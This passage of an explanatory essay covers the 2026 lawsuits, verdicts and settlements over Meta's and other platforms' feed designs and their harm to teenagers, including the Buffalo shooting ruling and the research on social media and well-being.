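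The comparison with a newspaper has a weakness, because an editor reads the letter before printing it. Law360's *Meta's Newspaper Analogy Doesn't Sway Instagram Judge* reported that a Massachusetts judge pushed back when Meta compared Instagram's design to front-page decisions. Nobody at Meta sees most of what Instagram puts at the top of a teenager's feed, and no two teenagers get the same feed.

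### The verdicts of March 2026

For years these defenses kept most suits from reaching a jury. In March 2026, two juries ruled against the companies on consecutive days in cases about harm to children.

In the first verdict, on March 24, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act 75,000 times. It set the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, or $375 million in total, PPC Land reports. According to NPR's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*, jurors decided that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation. Zhao writes that the jury also found that Instagram had recommended the accounts of potential abusers to minors. Presumably nobody at Meta wanted that result, but the jury ruled on what the company knew and hid.

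On March 25, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become hooked on their services as a child, according to ABA Journal's *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech*. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. The companies argued that their platforms are safe for most young users, which could be true even if the platforms harmed this plaintiff.

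Meta then asked the judge to throw out the verdict under Section 230, arguing that the plaintiff was addicted to other people's posts and not to the platforms themselves, as Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reported. On June 9, the judge refused the companies a new trial, reasoning that the verdict rested on design features rather than content. Meta appealed in July, according to the Associated Press's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). YouTube also appealed, according to Twin Cities News Talk's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026).

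### A nuisance, like smoke

New Mexico also argued that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, an old legal category for things that harm a whole community, such as a factory's smoke. After a separate trial without a jury in May, Judge Bryan Biedscheid agreed on August 6. He found that the platforms are "a significant contributing cause" of a mental health crisis among the state's teenagers (Hendrix, 2026, *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*). He ordered Meta to establish a $567 million fund, in addition to the jury's $375 million, and $420 million of the fund will pay for treatment.

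Biedscheid compared the platforms to factories and the psychological harm to their pollution, according to PBS News (2026). The comparison suits an effect nobody chose, because a factory owner wants to sell steel and makes smoke without meaning to. Volack and Zahn (2026) report in *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* that Biedscheid found Meta intentionally used endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and recommendations to keep people on its platforms. On this account, Meta chose engagement and the harm was a by-product.

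The order requires warnings, restrictions on AI chatbots and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, about three hours a day. It applies only to children in New Mexico and sets no deadline for the new features. Meta has said it will appeal.

Judge Biedscheid accepted the state's theory of harm, and endless scrolling and autoplay were among the features he blamed. But he refused the state's request to make Meta remove them. He thought that changing features common to the whole industry was a job for lawmakers or regulators, and that an order against one company might put it at an unreasonable disadvantage. He also thought an order might conflict with Section 230 and the First Amendment, because those features directly affect how posts appear.

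### The settlement with the states

A larger case went to trial in Oakland, California, in August. States accused Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to encourage compulsive use by children and of misleading the public about the risks. California's lawyer put the sum at stake at $193 billion, while Meta put it at $1.4 trillion, according to *The Meta social media trial* (Stanciuc, 2026). The jury's role was only advisory.

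On August 26, in the second week of the trial, Meta agreed to settle with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. New Mexico was not among them. Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years and another $5 billion if other large platforms adopt similar protections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). Some other reports put the total closer to $18 billion. The agreement still needed court approval when the states announced it.

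The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main terms for users under 18:

- Meta will limit them to two hours a day by default, and only a parent can lift the limit.
- Meta will block their access between midnight and 6 a.m. unless a parent lifts the block.
- Meta will stop showing them how many likes a post has.
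- They will be able to choose a feed that isn't personalized.

An independent auditor will check that Meta complies. If other platforms agree to similar terms, the daily limit will fall to one hour and the nightly block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. If only one operator limits teenagers' time, it may lose them to a rival, and a rule that applies to every operator reduces that loss.

Only the option of an unpersonalized feed affects the ranking directly. The time limits reduce how long teenagers spend with a feed but don't change what it promotes, so a ranking that favors quarrels could still promote them for two hours a day. Time limits may still be a sensible remedy when nobody knows exactly which part of a system causes the harm.

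The settlement ended the trial before the court decided anything, and other cases have ended the same way. The first school district case due for a federal trial, from Breathitt County in Kentucky, ended in May when all four companies it had sued settled, according to Fortune (2026). In Los Angeles, jury selection for a trial of Meta and Snap began on October 28, according to CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial*. The two plaintiffs blamed the platforms' design for depression, anxiety and eating disorders. Meta settled that Friday, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*, and Snap settled the following Monday, November 2, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026), so no jury heard the case.

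### The Buffalo shooting

In May 2022, a white gunman murdered ten Black people and wounded three others at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. Survivors and relatives sued several platforms, arguing that feeds designed to promote extreme posts and encourage compulsive use had helped radicalize him. The state's intermediate court dismissed the suits in 2025, and New York's highest court upheld the dismissal by four votes to three on November 23, 2026 (Peltz, 2026, *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*).

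For most of the defendants, the court gave a different reason from the lower court's. It relied on causation rather than Section 230 for Meta, YouTube and Reddit. It held that, even if everything in the complaints was true, the murders were not "a natural and foreseeable consequence" of how the companies had designed their platforms. In the court's view, the gunman's actions were so extraordinary that they broke the chain of causation. The claims against Discord, Twitch, Amazon and 4chan failed under Section 230 because the complaints had not identified any addictive features of those services.

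A footnote limits the ruling to the case's unusual facts, in which the addictive features had allegedly harmed the gunman rather than the plaintiffs directly. The law professor Eric Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, infers that every legal question would still be open in an ordinary addiction case. The ruling wouldn't decide a New York suit by the man with the illness posts, because he would be claiming harm to himself.

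Judge Caitlin Halligan cast the fourth vote against the plaintiffs, but she agreed with the three dissenters that they had properly alleged a wrongful, addictive design, so four of the seven judges accepted that part of the case. Halligan also wrote that the court's older test for Section 230, which protects traditional editorial functions, does little to settle whether modern platforms perform them. But she noted that the gunman had planned the attack painstakingly, and she knew of no case in which a court had held that provocative content legally caused a violent crime.

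The dissenters thought the plaintiffs had shown enough for the case to continue. In an opinion by Judge Jenny Rivera, they pointed to the gunman's diary, in which he called himself an "addict" and wrote that his mental health had seriously degraded.

The disagreement depends partly on how specific a company's foresight must be. Suppose a feed used by 200 million people pushes one user in ten million toward violence (invented figures). The operator could expect about twenty violent users without being able to predict any single attack. That kind of foresight was enough in the example of the survey and the fifty models. Halligan would not extend that standard to crimes, because platforms might then be liable for any harmful act that correlates with using them.

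### Design, content and causation

The rulings answer different questions, so a win or a loss in one of them can't be read as a general answer about feeds.

| Ruling | Result | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| Force v. Facebook, 2019 | Dismissed | Content: matching posts to users counted as publishing |
| Anderson v. TikTok, 2024 | Allowed to continue | Content: recommendations counted as TikTok's own speech |
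| M.P. v. Meta, 2025 | Dismissed | Content, and a weak causal link |
| New Mexico jury, March 2026 | $375 million | Meta's own conduct, including what it concealed |
| Los Angeles jury, March 2026 | $6 million | Design, and the harm to one user |
| New Mexico judge, August 2026 | $567 million | Design, and its contribution to harm across the state |
| Patterson v. Meta, November 2026 | Dismissed | Causation for Meta, YouTube and Reddit; Section 230 for the rest |

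Critics doubt that design and content can be separated. They argue that any harm from endless scrolling must depend on what people see, since nobody would stay up scrolling through a telephone directory. Endless scrolling and notifications can be described without mentioning any posts, but a recommender is harder to describe that way because all it does is choose posts. Halligan noticed the same problem in Patterson, where the plaintiffs accepted that racist content was a necessary link between the design and the murders. Critics also say that if a company has to pay because its ranking showed someone lawful posts, it will hide such posts from everyone, including people who would benefit from them.

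The objection is stronger against some claims than others. A jury can punish a company for deceiving parents, or consider whether a notification at 2 a.m. was reasonable, without deciding what anyone should be allowed to read. But a court that ordered a feed to stop promoting angry posts would have to decide which posts are too angry.

The critics also question the plaintiffs. On the blog Techdirt, Mike Masnick argues that lawyers and parents hoping for a large payment are behind many of the suits. He cites a teenager known as R.K.C., who dropped a case against Meta in July, shortly before trial. R.K.C. had just been required to disclose asking ChatGPT about a father's remark that the case would make them a million dollars. Masnick also points to other sources of trauma in the life of the woman who won in Los Angeles. These details matter for the individual cases, but a greedy plaintiff can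 still have been injured.

The scientific objection is more serious. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analyzed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use, including television and games as well as social media, explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being, a correlation of about 0.06. A 2023 report by the US National Academies of Sciences concluded that existing research didn't show that social media changes adolescents' health across the population. Experiments have found some effect on adults. In 2018, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks, and the participants' reported well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations. But quitting a platform removes friends' messages and the news along with the ranking, so this result doesn't isolate the ranking's effect.

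A verdict can't settle whether platforms harm teenagers in general, because a jury decides whether it is more likely than not that a defendant harmed a particular person. Suppose 10 in 100 teenagers who seldom use a platform become depressed, compared with 13 in 100 heavy users, and the platform causes the whole difference. Only three of the 13 depressed heavy users, or 23 percent, became depressed because of it. If all 13 sued with only these statistics as evidence, each should lose, even though the platform had harmed three of them. A jury could also correctly find from a woman's own history that a platform harmed her, even if the average effect on teenagers was zero.

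A state that sues over a public nuisance doesn't have to identify the three, because its claim covers the combined harm to everyone. That makes population studies more relevant to New Mexico's case than to the suits brought by individuals. The four main platforms faced more than 3,000 individual suits in July, according to Claims Journal's *Snap Nears Settlement of Addiction Case Ahead of Jury Trial* (2026). The states' settlement leaves those suits in place, and each plaintiff who reaches a jury will have to prove what a feed did to one person.
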